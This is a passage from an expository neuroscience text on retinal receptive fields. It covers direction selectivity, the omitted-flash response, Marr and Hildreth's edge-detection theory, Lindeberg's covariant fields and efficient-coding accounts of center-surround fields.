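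| 17 | 8.3 | 1.6 | 13.9 |
| 34 | 8.4 | 3.4 | 6.3 |

The cell fired far less in the null order than the two separate responses would predict, so one slit must have inhibited the response to the other. Barlow and Levick proposed that each small region sends inhibition to its neighbor in the null direction, and that the inhibition outlasts the excitation. An object moving in the null direction therefore keeps entering places it has already inhibited, while one moving in the preferred direction leaves the inhibition behind.

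If this is right, an object that pauses should escape the veto, because the inhibition has time to decay. Barlow and Levick stopped a spot in the middle of a sweep in the null direction, and the cell fired a burst when the spot moved again. Very slow motion should escape too, and a spot moving in the null direction produced extra spikes at about 0.7 degrees per second but not at about 5.

Excitation also contributes to the mechanism. At a separation of 17, the preferred order produced 5.6 more spikes than the sum of the separate responses, and the null order produced 6.7 fewer. Barlow and Levick thought this extra excitation was less important than the inhibition. It was gone at a separation of 34, where the inhibition was still clear.

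The inhibition comes from starburst amacrine cells, rather than the horizontal cells to which Barlow and Levick tentatively assigned it. A starburst cell's branches, or dendrites, spread out in all directions from the cell body. Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk traced the connections in *Wiring specificity in the direction-selectivity circuit of the retina* (2011). They measured each ganglion cell's preferred direction in a piece of mouse retina, then cut the same tissue into thin sections and followed the cells through electron microscope images. A ganglion cell's starburst synapses came mostly from dendrites pointing in its null direction. If the null direction is leftward, for example, most of the connected dendrites point left from cell bodies on the right. Meister regards this one-sided inhibition as a large part of the explanation for direction selectivity, and as close to what Barlow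 and Levick had envisioned.

The starburst dendrite also has its own direction preference. Wu, Kim and colleagues (2023) report in *Two mechanisms for direction selectivity in a model of the primate starburst amacrine cell* that recordings from mouse, rabbit and now macaque all show a stronger signal near the dendrite's tip when a stimulus moves outward from the cell body than when it moves inward. A dendrite that points in the ganglion cell's null direction is therefore most active, and inhibits the ganglion cell most, when the stimulus moves in that direction.

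The cause of this outward preference is less certain. One proposed cause is the dendrite's shape, since inputs that arrive in order from the cell body outward add up at the tip. Another is that slower bipolar cells connect near the cell body and faster ones further out, so their signals arrive together during outward motion. *Classical center-surround receptive fields facilitate novel object detection in retinal bipolar cells* (2022) notes that tests of the second idea have given conflicting results, and that they used stationary stimuli, which do not show how quickly bipolar cells respond to moving ones.

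If this circuit produces direction selectivity, ganglion cells should respond equally to both directions without starburst cells. Yoshida and colleagues had already killed the starburst cells in mice with a targeted toxin (*A key role of starburst amacrine cells in originating retinal directional selectivity and optokinetic eye movement*, 2001). The ganglion cells lost their preference for direction, and the mice no longer followed moving stripes with their eyes.

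### Two circuits for an omitted flash

An account of wiring can also reproduce a response but get its cause wrong. When a regular series of flashes stops, some ganglion cells fire a burst at a fixed delay after the next flash was due. The next flash is due 100 milliseconds after the last one at 10 flashes a second, and 167 milliseconds after it at 6 a second, so the burst comes about 67 milliseconds later in the slower series, as though the retina had stored the rhythm.

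Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, looked for the mechanism in an artificial network. Most of them had been part of the team that trained this network to predict the firing of salamander ganglion cells from natural movies. It also reproduced the response to an omitted flash, though its training had included no such flashes. It had three layers, the first with eight types of filter that resembled bipolar and amacrine cells. Tanaka and colleagues divided its output into contributions from each type:

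r(t) = Σ_c G_c(s) · (W_c ∗ s)

Here r(t) is the predicted firing rate and s is the recent stimulus. W_c ∗ s is the activity that the stimulus produces in filter type c, and G_c(s) is that type's effective weight on the output. This weight is the output's sensitivity to the filter, averaged as the stimulus rises from zero contrast to full strength. The contributions then add up exactly to the response.

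Three types accounted for most of the response. An off-type produced the small responses to the flashes themselves, and two on-types produced the burst. One on-type had a long memory that covered several flashes, so it contributed most when they came quickly, and it peaked early. The other responded only to the last flash and peaked late. As the flashes slowed, the early contribution shrank and the burst peaked later. Tanaka and colleagues proposed, as a testable hypothesis, that three bipolar pathways produce the response. The same method recovered existing explanations for three other retinal responses, which gave some reason to trust it.

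Ebert, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells is mediated by dynamical inhibitory synapses*, tested the living circuit in mice. They played series of 12 dark flashes at rates from 6 to 16 a second and plotted the delay from the last flash to the burst against the interval between flashes. A slope of 1 means that the delay grows by as much as the interval does. They then added strychnine, which blocks the transmitter glycine and so removes the inhibition from some amacrine cells. In 12 cells the average slope fell from 1.13 to 0.07. The burst still marked the end of the flashes, but no longer the time at which the next one was due.

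To explain this, Ebert and colleagues modeled an amacrine cell whose synapse weakens with use. Darkening excites the cell, and its inhibition delays the burst. Rapid flashes leave the synapse little time to recover, so its inhibition drops by about 30 percent and the burst comes early. With slow flashes, the inhibition drops by only about 10 percent, so the burst comes late. Holding the synapse's strength constant in the model reduced the slope to about 0.3. The model also predicted poorer timing after only 5 flashes, too few for the synapse to settle. In the experiment, the slope fell from 0.84 to 0.69, a smaller drop than in the model.

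The network's design helps explain the mistake. All its temporal filtering happens in the first layer, and none of its connections weaken with use, so it could match the timing only by combining filters with different time courses. The recorded responses fitted both circuits equally well, an example of underdetermination, and researchers needed a drug to tell the circuits apart.

Virgili and Marre cite the case as a warning that a deep network can reproduce a phenomenon and still give the wrong mechanism. Marre is also an author of the mouse study. That study does not quite rule out the network's mechanism, because the network was fitted to salamander cells, and Ebert and colleagues acknowledge that the salamander's mechanism may differ. An earlier study, largely in salamanders, found that the burst survived when amacrine inhibition was blocked, but did not check whether its timing still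 followed the rhythm. Testing this in salamanders would show whether the two animals share a circuit.

### Known parts, unexplained types

For the retina as a whole, Meister thinks the mechanistic project is close to complete. Researchers have identified roughly 100 to 140 types of neuron, in five classes, and the rules for which classes connect are so reliable that an exception came as a great surprise. He recalls three reviewers who each judged a newly reported phenomenon worth publishing and then each explained, independently, how the existing model of the retina would have predicted it. The subunits that a ganglion cell adds up turned out to be bipolar cells, so in its simplest form the model gives the ganglion cell's response as

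G = Σ w · N(B)

where B is the signal in each bipolar cell, N is the curve that applies its threshold, and w is the weight of its connection. Amacrine inhibition can enter as a further sum of the same form. With the right weights and curves, the model reproduces center-surround fields, direction selectivity, and the firing of cells that respond when an object moves differently from its background.

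The model explains less about what each part does. Horizontal cells sharpen spatial contrast and also help process color. One type of amacrine cell drives certain bipolar cells in dim light, but those bipolar cells drive it in bright light. Meister concludes that the circuit works as a whole and that it is not useful to assign each cell type a separate function. Researchers can still predict what happens when a type is missing.

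The model's flexibility is relevant to Marr's claim that nerve tissue could have produced other responses. Mathematicians have proved that a circuit like this, with enough suitable pathways, can approximate any function of the light pattern in space and time. A real retina has limited room for pathways, but the same few kinds of components, connected with different weights, produce its roughly 40 types of ganglion cell. The general wiring plan therefore cannot explain why the retina has these types rather than others.

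Meister agrees that researchers know the cell types and how they interact but have no "theory of why the cell types are what they are." He expects the answer to involve natural selection, and he doubts that so many types follow from efficient coding, the hypothesis that sensory neurons carry as much information as their limited resources allow.

He prefers the hypothesis that each type computes something a particular behavior needs. This fits one type in the mouse well, which responds to slow motion of the whole image and signals brain areas that move the eyes to compensate. The hypothesis is less successful at explaining how the mouse escapes an approaching predator. Some of its ganglion cells respond to dark, expanding shapes, but they also respond to flashed objects, which do not make the mouse flee. The brain probably has to combine signals from several types to recognize the threat.

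## Deriving the center-surround field from edge detection

Marr's theory of round receptive fields starts from the task of finding where brightness changes in an image. Marr and Hildreth (1980), in *Theory of Edge Detection*, argued that early vision must produce a description from which later stages can work out the surfaces in a scene. Boundaries, creases, markings and shadows all appear as changes in brightness, so finding those changes is the first step.

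### Blurring the image

The changes occur over very different distances. The edge of a printed letter is sharp, while the edge of a shadow may be very gradual, and no single filter is best for both. Marr and Hildreth therefore proposed blurring several copies of the image by different amounts and looking for changes in each copy separately. Blurring removes detail much finer than the width of the blur. It also prepares the image for the next step, taking a second derivative, which multiplies the strength of a grating by the square of its frequency. Without blurring, this step would amplify a faint ripple a hundred times more than a pattern with stripes ten times as wide.

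The blurring filter should pass a narrow range of frequencies, because its purpose is to limit the range of scales. It should also be narrow in position, so that each point of the blurred image averages only nearby points, because the things that cause changes of brightness are in particular places. Marr and Hildreth pointed out that the visible world consists mostly of contours, scratches, marks and shadows, and hardly ever of waves that spread across a scene and add together.

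These demands conflict because of the uncertainty principle:

Δx · Δf ≥ 1/(4π)

Here Δx is the filter's spread in position and Δf is its spread in spatial frequency, measured from zero. Both are standard deviations, calculated from the square of the filter's strength. At the minimum, a filter half as wide must pass twice the range of frequencies. Only the Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve, reaches this minimum.

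Marr and Hildreth also tried filters that violate one of the demands. A filter that passes only one octave (a doubling of frequency) has ripples in space, which produced false echoes beside every strong edge. A filter with abrupt boundaries in space lets in too wide a range of frequencies, and it found fewer changes. These trials support the choice of a smooth filter, but the uncertainty principle justifies only the blur. The finished filter, the second derivative of a Gaussian, has a product Δx · Δf about 3.4 times the minimum, so it is not optimal in the same sense.

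### A second derivative with no direction

Where an image goes from dark to light, brightness changes fastest at the middle of the edge, so the first derivative peaks there. The second derivative is positive on the dark side, negative on the light side, and zero in between. Marr called such a change of sign a zero-crossing. The six-point example of convolution has a zero-crossing between the outputs −10 and +10.

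A derivative usually has a direction. Measuring how brightness changes from left to right will find a vertical edge but miss a horizontal one, so a visual system would need to filter the image at several orientations and combine the results. The Laplacian avoids this by adding the second derivatives in two perpendicular directions:

∇² = ∂²/∂x² + ∂²/∂y²

The Laplacian is the simplest differential operator that gives the same result however the image is turned. For a vertical edge, its first term is the second derivative of brightness across the edge, and its second term is the second derivative along it. If brightness is constant along the edge, or changes at a steady rate, the second term is zero and the Laplacian crosses zero exactly where the first term does. If brightness varies unevenly along the edge, the crossing moves to one side. Marr and Hildreth expected brightness in blurred images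 to be constant or change at a nearly steady rate along edges, so that one round filter could replace several oriented ones.

Blurring an image and then taking its Laplacian gives the same result as a single convolution with the Laplacian of the Gaussian. With the sign reversed, so that the center is positive, this filter is

−∇²G(r) = (1/πσ⁴) (1 − r²/2σ²) exp(−r²/2σ²)

where r is the distance from the middle and σ is the width of the blur. The filter is positive out to r = √2 σ and negative beyond that, and its weights add up to zero. This is an on-center field. According to the derivation, it is round because a filter without a preferred direction saves computation, and it has an opposing surround because a second derivative ignores uniform light.

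The usual formula for such a field, the difference of Gaussians, is very similar. If its two parts have equal total weight, it takes on exactly the shape of ∇²G as their widths approach each other, but the parts then almost cancel and leave a very weak response. The following values, calculated from the formula, show the compromise:

| Surround width ÷ center width | Peak sensitivity, compared with the center alone | Range of frequencies passed at half the peak sensitivity |
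|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7% | 1.8 octaves |
| 1.6 | 33% | 1.8 octaves |
| 3.0 | 68% | 2.1 octaves |

Marr and Hildreth chose 1:1.6 because it gives a usable response while keeping the range of frequencies narrow. At this ratio the two curves are hard to tell apart. But the ratio is an engineering compromise and does not follow from the task of finding edges.

The filter ∇²G has a bandwidth of 1.25 octaves, measured between the frequencies at which its power is half the maximum. Marr cared about this number because of a theorem by B. F. Logan. Under certain conditions, a signal less than one octave wide can be rebuilt from its zero-crossings alone, apart from its overall strength. If that held for vision, a map of zero-crossings would lose almost no information. However, the filter is slightly too broad for the theorem, which also covers only one-dimensional signals. Marr could cite only an encouraging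 experiment in which Keith Nishihara reconstructed filtered images from the positions and slopes of their zero-crossings.

Even an accurate zero-crossing may not correspond to a physical edge. Marr and Hildreth added the assumption that zero-crossings with the same position and orientation in filters of neighboring sizes have a single physical cause, such as a boundary or a shadow. This holds if the causes of brightness changes are confined to particular places. It would fail in a world of overlapping waves, even with the same filters.

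### The comparison with recorded cells

Marr proposed that X cells, the ganglion cells that add up light approximately linearly, carry the output of this filter. On-center cells would carry its positive values and off-center cells its negative ones. In *Directional selectivity and its use in early visual processing* (1981), Marr and Ullman compared the filter with published recordings from the retina and the lateral geniculate body. The stimuli were an edge and two bars, 0.5 and 2.5 times as wide as the center of the field. They predicted the firing by adding the positive or negative part of the filter's output to a small resting discharge.

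Marr called the qualitative agreement between the predicted and recorded curves very good, but they were only shown side by side, with no measure of fit. The recordings also came from cells that Marr and his colleagues had identified as X cells. The test was easy to pass, because Enroth-Cugell and Robson had already shown that a difference of Gaussians describes X cells, and many filters with a center and a wider opposing surround would produce similar curves. The agreement supports the filter as a description of the cells, but it is little evidence that they help to find edges. Even the description is approximate, because real ganglion cells respond somewhat to uniform light and ∇²G does not.

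The other comparison was with human vision. In 1969, Colin Blakemore and Fergus Campbell reported that looking at a high-contrast grating makes people temporarily less sensitive to gratings of similar frequency and orientation. This supported an earlier proposal by Campbell and John Robson that vision uses separate channels, each tuned to a range of frequencies. Hugh Wilson and James Bergen later estimated the channels' shapes from the contrast people needed to detect patterns. Their model has four channels at each place in the visual field, each with the profile of a difference of Gaussians:

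| Channel | Width of the center at the middle of gaze (sixtieths of a degree) | Ratio of center width to surround width |
|---|---|---|
| N | 3.1 | 1:1.75 |
| S | 6.2 | 1:1.75 |
| T | 11.7 | 1:3.0 |
| U | 21 | 1:3.0 |

The N and S channels, which respond for as long as a stimulus lasts, are close to the theoretical ratio of 1:1.6. Wilson told Marr and Hildreth that his method was accurate to about 10 percent, which is too coarse to distinguish his curves from ∇²G. The T and U channels, which respond mainly to change, fit less well. The theory did not predict the sizes of the channels, which Marr and Hildreth took from Wilson's data. They also credited such measurements with helping to make a detailed theory possible, so the theory matches the data partly because it was based on them.

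Physiologists had reported ganglion cells in the monkey with, for example, a center sensitive to red light and a surround sensitive to green. Marr saw no reason to doubt the reports, but he could not reconcile these cells with ∇²G, because they mixed color and position. A cell with a green center and a red surround would fire all over a uniform lawn, and its zero-crossings would mean nothing. He predicted that fields should either add red and green or subtract one from the other at each point, with the same center-surround shape in both cases.

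### Simple cells as AND gates

A neuron cannot easily detect that other neurons are signaling exactly zero, but Marr and Hildreth noticed that it can detect a zero-crossing from the activity on either side. An on-center cell is active on one side of the crossing and an off-center cell is active on the other, so a cell that fires only when both are active (an AND gate) will detect a crossing between them. To detect a crossing at a particular orientation, a cell could take input from two parallel columns, one of on-center cells and one of off-center cells, and fire only when all of them are active together. Marr and Hildreth proposed that some simple cells work this way.

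Hubel and Wiesel's simple cell also receives rows of inputs, but it adds them. If its threshold is 6 units, it fires when the on-center row supplies 10 units and the off-center row supplies none. An AND gate would not respond to that input. Marr and Hildreth preferred the AND gate because a cell that adds its inputs may fire harder for a bright edge than for a dim bar, so you can't tell from its firing which is present. They also argued that measuring second derivatives requires only three or four orientations, while simple cells divide the range of orientations into about twelve.

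Marr and Ullman extended the gate to detect motion. When an edge with its bright side on the left moves right past a fixed point, the on-center output there rises. When the edge moves left, the output falls. A third input carrying this rate of change would make the gate respond to only one direction. Unlike the mechanism Barlow and Levick found in the rabbit, this one does not need to compare two places at different times.

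Marr and Ullman assigned the third input, the rate of change of a weighted sum of brightness, to Y cells. This rate is zero whenever the sum stays constant, yet Y cells fire when a grating appears without changing the sum.

If a cell acts as an AND gate for on-center and off-center inputs, it should stop responding when it loses either one. In 1982, Peter Schiller reported silencing the on-center pathway in monkeys with a drug. Cells in the visual cortex no longer responded to light edges, but they still responded to dark ones and still preferred particular orientations. This rules out a strict gate for those cells. Marr and Hildreth had allowed for a weaker gate, but they considered a strong interaction between the two inputs essential.

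Reid and Alonso later traced which cells in the thalamus excite a simple cell, but not how the simple cell combines their signals, so their results cannot distinguish between the two models. In his foreword to Marr's book, Ullman wrote that physiologists still often treat the first visual area as a bank of oriented filters, though many suspect it provides a richer description.

### A retinal theory that Marr gave up

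In 1974, Marr had interpreted the retina differently, as computing lightness, which is roughly the share of incoming light that a surface reflects. Lightness is hard to compute because a gray surface in bright light can send the eye as much light as a white one in shade. Edwin Land and John McCann had proposed a solution, the retinex theory, which Berthold Horn had turned into a method for two-dimensional images. Lighting usually changes gradually across a scene, while reflectance often changes abruptly, so Horn's method passes the image through a center-surround filter, discards small outputs as effects of the lighting, and reconstructs the image from the large ones.

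By the time he wrote *Vision*, Marr no longer believed that the lightness theory was a correct analysis of the retina. He objected that the theory has no rule for how large an output must be to count. If the threshold is too low, the effects of lighting remain, and if it is too high, useful shading disappears. The theory also doesn't explain why a gray patch looks darker beside a lighter one even under uniform lighting, and it processes red, green and blue separately, while many cells in the retina already compare colors. The lightness theory shows that a computational theory can have a definite task and a workable method and still be false.

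The first step of Horn's method uses the same kind of filter as edge detection, so the shape of a field reveals little about its task. If ganglion cells turn out to serve some other purpose, center-surround filters will still be good for finding edges, as Marr and Hildreth's mathematics shows, and some later stage of vision might use them that way. But this will no longer explain why the retina has such fields. Marr and Hildreth's proposal also covers only X and Y cells, leaving most types of ganglion cell unexplained.

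### Fields that match across views

The computer scientist Tony Lindeberg derives receptive fields for simple cells from similar mathematics without assuming that the cells detect edges. His paper *On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex* (2025) starts from the fact that an object's image changes with the observer's view of it. Moving closer enlarges the image, looking from an angle stretches or compresses it, and relative motion makes it slide across the retina. The same event can also happen faster or slower. People recognize the object or event despite these changes.

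Lindeberg requires the family of receptive fields to be covariant, which means that when the image changes in one of these ways, another member of the family must give the matching response to the new image. Suppose brightness on a surface rises by 10 units per degree of visual angle. From half the distance, the image is twice as large and brightness rises by only 5 units per degree. A filter that measures this slope would give 10 for the distant view and 5 for the near one. Multiplying each filter's output by its width makes the responses match, provided the system has filters of both sizes. A filter 0.2 degrees wide then gives 2 for the distant view, and one 0.4 degrees wide gives 2 for the near view.

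For a still image, Lindeberg's fields have the form

T(x) = σᵐ ∂ᵐ_φ g(x; Σ)

where g is a Gaussian blob, and the matrix Σ sets its size, elongation and orientation. The symbol ∂ᵐ_φ means taking the derivative m times in the direction φ, and σ is the width of the blob in that direction. With m = 1 the field has one excitatory and one inhibitory region side by side, and with m = 2 it has a central strip with two flanks. Both resemble simple cells. For moving images, the blob travels at a preferred velocity, and a second filter blurs the signal over time.

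The theory assumes that simple cells sum light linearly, and that within one receptive field the change between two views is approximately a uniform stretch or shift. It therefore leaves out strongly curved surfaces, deforming objects and sudden accelerations, and it also ignores the loss of detail away from the center of gaze. Covariance mainly explains why there should be a variety of fields. It does not by itself imply Gaussian derivatives, because a family of stretched, rotated and moving copies of almost any filter would also be covariant. The Gaussian shape comes from further assumptions in Lindeberg's earlier work, about symmetries of the environment and consistent treatment of different scales.

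The 2025 predictions concern this variety. Stretching or turning a flat image takes four numbers to describe, its velocity takes two, and the speed of an event takes one. In the fullest version of the theory, simple cells should therefore differ in seven ways:

| Property that should vary | Evidence or argument |
|---|---|
| Size | Later stages could compute larger sizes from the smallest |
| Preferred orientation | Maps of the cat's cortex show cells for all orientations |
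| Elongation | Some cells are much more narrowly tuned to orientation than others, and fields reconstructed in mice vary fivefold |
| Angle between the stripes and the long axis of the field | A few published fields appear to be skewed in this way |
| Preferred direction of motion | Recorded cells in monkeys prefer many directions |
| Preferred speed | Fits to cells in monkeys range from 0.68 to 48 degrees per second |
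| Duration of the response | Later stages could compute longer durations from the shortest |

The evidence for different orientations, directions and speeds is good, but physiologists knew about this variety before the theory. The evidence for elongation is partly indirect. In Lindeberg's model, longer fields are more narrowly tuned to orientation, so differences in tuning suggest differences in length. But thresholds and inhibition also affect the tuning of real cells. The skewed fields are a more unusual prediction and have the least support.

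Evidence against the theory is harder to specify. Lindeberg allows for simple cells at one place all having the same size, even though this would seem to refute the first prediction. Blurring an image with a Gaussian of width 3 and then with one of width 4 has the same effect as a single blur of width 5, because the squares of the widths add. The cortex could therefore represent only the finest scale at first and compute the coarser ones in later stages. The same argument applies to duration. Lindeberg also suggests that different species may cover different ranges, and that the matching between views may happen in higher visual areas.

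The predictions about elongation and skew are easier to refute. If mapping showed that simple cells in cats and monkeys all have nearly the same elongation, or that their stripes always run parallel to one axis of the field, the full version would be wrong. A more direct test would be to show an animal a textured surface from two angles and check whether some cells' responses to the first view match other cells' responses to the second, as the equations require. Variety alone would be weaker evidence, since rival theories such as sparse coding also predict cells with many orientations and sizes.

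Simple cells could have some other task and still have covariant fields, which later stages could use to recognize objects from different angles. Covariance would then be a useful side effect, not the reason the fields exist. This objection is weaker against Lindeberg's argument than against Marr and Hildreth's, because matching one view with another helps an animal recognize things, follow them and reach for them. But since so many tasks would benefit from covariant fields, finding such fields would not show which task the cells perform.

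## Deriving the center-surround field from efficient coding, and testing it

Efficient coding derives the center-surround field from the limits of the optic nerve, without assuming anything about how later stages of vision use the signal. A human eye has about 100 million photoreceptors but only about a million optic nerve fibers, and every spike uses energy. In 1961, Horace Barlow proposed that ganglion cells fire little for predictable input and more for unexpected input. *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* describes this as a simple way to reduce redundancy, the repetition of the same information by different cells or at different times. Images are highly redundant because neighboring points tend to have similar brightness. If one point has a brightness of 102 and the points around it average 100, a cell with a center and an opposing surround can subtract the average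 and signal only the difference of 2.

Virgili and Marre list four things that any theory of this kind must specify: the statistics of the input, the form of the code, the objective and the constraints. The form of the code is the range of filters and response curves that the cells may have. The objective is usually to transmit as much information as possible, where information means the amount by which a response reduces uncertainty about the input, measured in bits. The constraints may include noise, the number of cells and the energy cost of spikes. In the notation of Młynarski (2025), in *Origins and objectives of computational diversity in sensory populations*, slightly simplified, the theory looks for

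θ* = argmax ⟨U(θ) − λC(θ)⟩

where θ stands for the cell's adjustable properties, such as the weights of its field. U measures how well the cell meets the objective, C is the cost, and λ sets how heavily the cost counts. The angle brackets mean an average over natural input and noise, and θ* is the setting with the highest average. Theorists call a theory normative if it derives a cell's properties as the best solution to a stated problem in this way. When its prediction fails, any of the four parts may be at fault.

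### Whitening and noise

In most photographs of natural scenes, power falls as 1/k², where k is the spatial frequency. A filter with gain K(k) multiplies the amplitude of each grating by K(k), and therefore its power by K(k)². For the output to have equal power at every frequency, K(k)²/k² must be constant, so the gain must be proportional to k. This filtering, called whitening, removes the correlation between neighboring points. It resembles Marr and Hildreth's edge detection, but that method uses a second derivative, whose gain is proportional to k².

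Pure whitening would work badly in a real eye, because photoreceptor signals contain noise. Some noise is unavoidable, since light arrives as separate photons at random moments. Suppose the noise has the same power, N², at every frequency. The finest details of the image then have less power than the noise, yet a gain of k would amplify them the most. A standard remedy is to multiply the gain at each frequency by the image's share of the total power:

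(1/k²) / (1/k² + N²) = 1/(1 + N²k²)

Combining this with the whitening gain k produces a simplified version of the retinal filter:

K(k) = k/(1 + N²k²)

The gain is highest at k = 1/N, the frequency at which the image and the noise have equal power.

| Spatial frequency k | Power in the image | Gain in bright light (N² = 0.01) | Gain in dim light (N² = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
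| 2 | 0.25 | 1.92 | 1.00 (peak) |
| 10 | 0.01 | 5.00 (peak) | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.0004 | 1.92 | 0.08 |

In bright light, the gain at k = 1 is a fifth of its maximum, because the surround cancels most of the center's response to broad stripes. In dim light, it is four fifths of the maximum, so the field has a wider center and a broad, shallow surround. Averaging neighboring signals works better than subtracting them when each photoreceptor is unreliable. Consistent with this, Barlow, Richard FitzHugh and Kuffler reported in 1957 that recordings from cat ganglion cells showed the surround losing its effect once the eye had adapted to the dark.

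Atick and Redlich (1992), in *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, worked out a fuller version. They included blurring by the eye's optics and assumed that the noise comes mainly from photons, so that it depends on the light level. Relative to mean brightness, photon noise has 25 times as much power when the light is 25 times dimmer, which is the difference between the last two columns of the table.

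Atick and Redlich's formula also differs from the simplified filter at high frequencies. It approximately follows two laws known from experiments on human vision. For broad stripes, the contrast a person needs to see a grating stays the same as the light dims (Weber's law). For fine stripes, sensitivity falls with the square root of the luminance (the De Vries-Rose law). The simplified filter follows the first law, because N hardly matters when k is small, but not the second. If sensitivity is proportional to gain, the second law predicts that dimming the light 25-fold reduces the gain for fine stripes fivefold, but the gain in the table falls about 24-fold at k = 50. Atick and Redlich compared their predictions with measurements of human contrast sensitivity, which tests the theory on the visual system as a whole rather than on ganglion cells.

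Whitening fixes how strongly the filter passes each grating but not the gratings' relative positions, so it does not determine the shape of the field. The same freedom appears with only two cells. Suppose they carry uncorrelated signals a and b with equal variance. Two other cells that carry (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also uncorrelated and have the same variance, so decorrelation gives no reason to prefer either pair. With many cells the alternatives are endless, and most look nothing like a center with a surround. Deriving round fields requires a further assumption, for example that each field is as compact as possible.

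In 2006, Daniel Graham, Damon Chandler and David Field argued that "whitening" had become a name for two different hypotheses, decorrelation and response equalization. Decorrelation is about the tuning of each cell, whose response should rise with spatial frequency to offset the falling power of natural images at higher frequencies. Response equalization is about the relative gain of different cells. A cell with a small field responds to fine detail, which has little power, so it needs a higher gain to be as active on average as a cell with a large field. Published data fitted response equalization well, but in simulations neither hypothesis was enough to explain the center-surround field. They proposed that both are needed, together with a limit on the size or wiring of each cell. This brings anatomy into the normative theory, because the best field now depends partly on wiring.

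### Populations of noisy cells

Karklin and Simoncelli (2011), in *Efficient coding of natural images with a population of noisy Linear-Nonlinear neurons*, obtained round fields without a separate requirement that fields be small. They optimized 100 model cells together, using patches of outdoor photographs 16 pixels wide and 16 high. The response of cell j is

r_j = f_j(w_j · (x + n_x)) + n_r

where x is the image patch, w_j is the cell's list of weights and f_j is its response curve. The term n_x is noise in the input, and n_r is noise in the cell's own firing. Starting from random weights and curves, a program gradually adjusted both to maximize

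I(X; R) − Σ_j λ_j ⟨r_j⟩

The first term is the information that all the responses together carry about the image. The second is a penalty on each cell's average firing rate. Karklin and Simoncelli set the penalty so that each cell produced an average of one spike per image.

With substantial noise, the program produced 41 on-center and 59 off-center cells. Each group covered the whole patch, and the off-center fields were smaller. In the primate retina, too, off-center cells are more numerous and have smaller fields. When Karklin and Simoncelli reduced both kinds of noise almost to zero, the best fields became striped, like those of simple cells. In this model, noise therefore determines whether the field is round or striped, as well as affecting its size. Under noisy conditions, cells with the low-noise fields transmitted about 10 fewer bits per image, or needed about 50 percent more spikes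 to transmit the same amount.

The result depends on the noise levels Karklin and Simoncelli chose. They matched the firing noise to the variability of real ganglion cells, but the input noise was large compared with the variation of a single pixel. Lowering the input noise reduced the number of on-center cells, and adding cells to the population restored the balance. The model can therefore explain the surplus of off-center cells only if the retina works under similar conditions. Another explanation, mentioned by Młynarski, is that natural scenes contain more points that are darker than their surroundings than points that are brighter.

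A simpler reason to have both on- and off-cells is that together they can signal the same range of brightness with fewer spikes. Suppose brightness, relative to the average, takes the values −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often. A single cell that covers this range with 0 to 6 spikes needs 3 spikes on average. If an on-cell covers the positive values and an off-cell the negative ones, each with up to 3 spikes, they need an average of about 1.7 spikes between them. Julijana Gjorgjieva, Haim Sompolinsky and Meister found in a 2014 model that an on-cell paired with an off-cell transmits as much information as two cells of the same type but uses less energy.

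Efficient coding also predicts where the fields should be. The fields of one cell type tile the retina in an arrangement called a mosaic. Bart Borghuis and colleagues calculated in 2008 that the spacing of fields in the guinea pig maximizes the information transmitted about natural scenes. However, Doi and Lewicki point out in *A Simple Model of Optimal Population Coding for Sensory Systems* (2014) that this calculation assumed center-surround fields instead of deriving them. In their model, the same spacing is not the best under all conditions.

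The mosaics of on- and off-cells are also coordinated with each other. In 2021, Suva Roy and colleagues reported that on-center and off-center fields lie further apart than they would if the two mosaics were independent. Optimized populations like those Karklin and Simoncelli studied develop the same arrangement, but only at some noise levels.

The prediction about noise and surrounds can be tested within a single eye. A mouse sees the bright sky with one part of its retina and the darker ground with another, so the surrounds should differ between the two. Gupta, Młynarski and colleagues (2023), in *Panoramic visual statistics shape retina-wide organization of receptive fields*, mapped thousands of ganglion cells across the mouse retina. Cells that view the ground, where noise is stronger relative to the signal, had broad and shallow surrounds, while cells that view the sky had sharp ones.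 The fields changed rapidly near the horizon. This is better evidence than the match with on- and off-cells, because the theory predicted the difference before anyone knew whether retinas have it. It is not conclusive, since sharper surrounds above the horizon might also help a mouse spot birds.

### Do the cells remove correlations?

Dan, Atick and Reid (1996) looked for whitening over time in *Efficient Coding of Natural Scenes in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus*. They showed movies to anesthetized cats while recording from X-cells in the thalamus. At low spatial frequencies, power in natural movies falls roughly as the inverse square of temporal frequency, so between 3 and 15 cycles per second it drops about 25-fold. In the spike trains of 51 cells, power over the same range varied by only 10.3 percent on average.

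A flat spectrum alone would be weak evidence, because random spikes also have one, so Dan and colleagues used white noise as a control. For all 75 cells in this part of the study, response power to white noise rose with frequency. The cells must therefore amplify rapid changes, by about the amount needed to offset the weakness of those changes in natural movies. Linear filters measured with white noise also predicted the cells' responses to movies closely, which suggests that the filters do most of the whitening. But Dan and colleagues studied only the timing of each cell's own spikes and did not test whether neighboring cells repeat each other's signals.

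In 2012, Pitkow and Meister tested whether the retina decorrelates its input. They stimulated isolated salamander retinas with flicker whose correlations in space and time resembled those of natural scenes, and compared the firing of pairs of ganglion cells. For cells whose fields were 300 micrometers apart, the retina reduced the correlations by 92 percent, which supports the idea. However, the surrounds accounted for only about 25 percent of the reduction. About 60 percent came from nonlinear processing, such as the threshold for firing, and about 15 percent from random variation in the spikes.

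A small example shows how a threshold reduces correlation. Let the input to an on-cell take the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and let an off-cell receive the same values with the opposite sign. The two inputs have a correlation of −1. If each cell fires one spike only when its input exceeds 1.5, the on-cell fires only for the last value and the off-cell only for the first. The correlation between their spikes is −0.25.

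Pitkow and Meister also calculated that a high threshold helps a noisy cell transmit more information with the same average number of spikes. The thresholds of salamander and macaque cells were close to optimal. Efficient coding thus better explains why ganglion cells are silent most of the time than why they have surrounds. But the calculation does not show that the surrounds are inefficient, because, as Doi and Lewicki note, Pitkow and Meister used measured receptive fields and assumed no noise in the input.

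Later work on salamanders found less complete decorrelation. Abbasi-Asl, Pehlevan and colleagues (2016), in *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace*, recorded 152 ganglion cells during natural movies. The cells' firing was less correlated than the scenes, but significant correlations remained and the spectrum was only partly flat.

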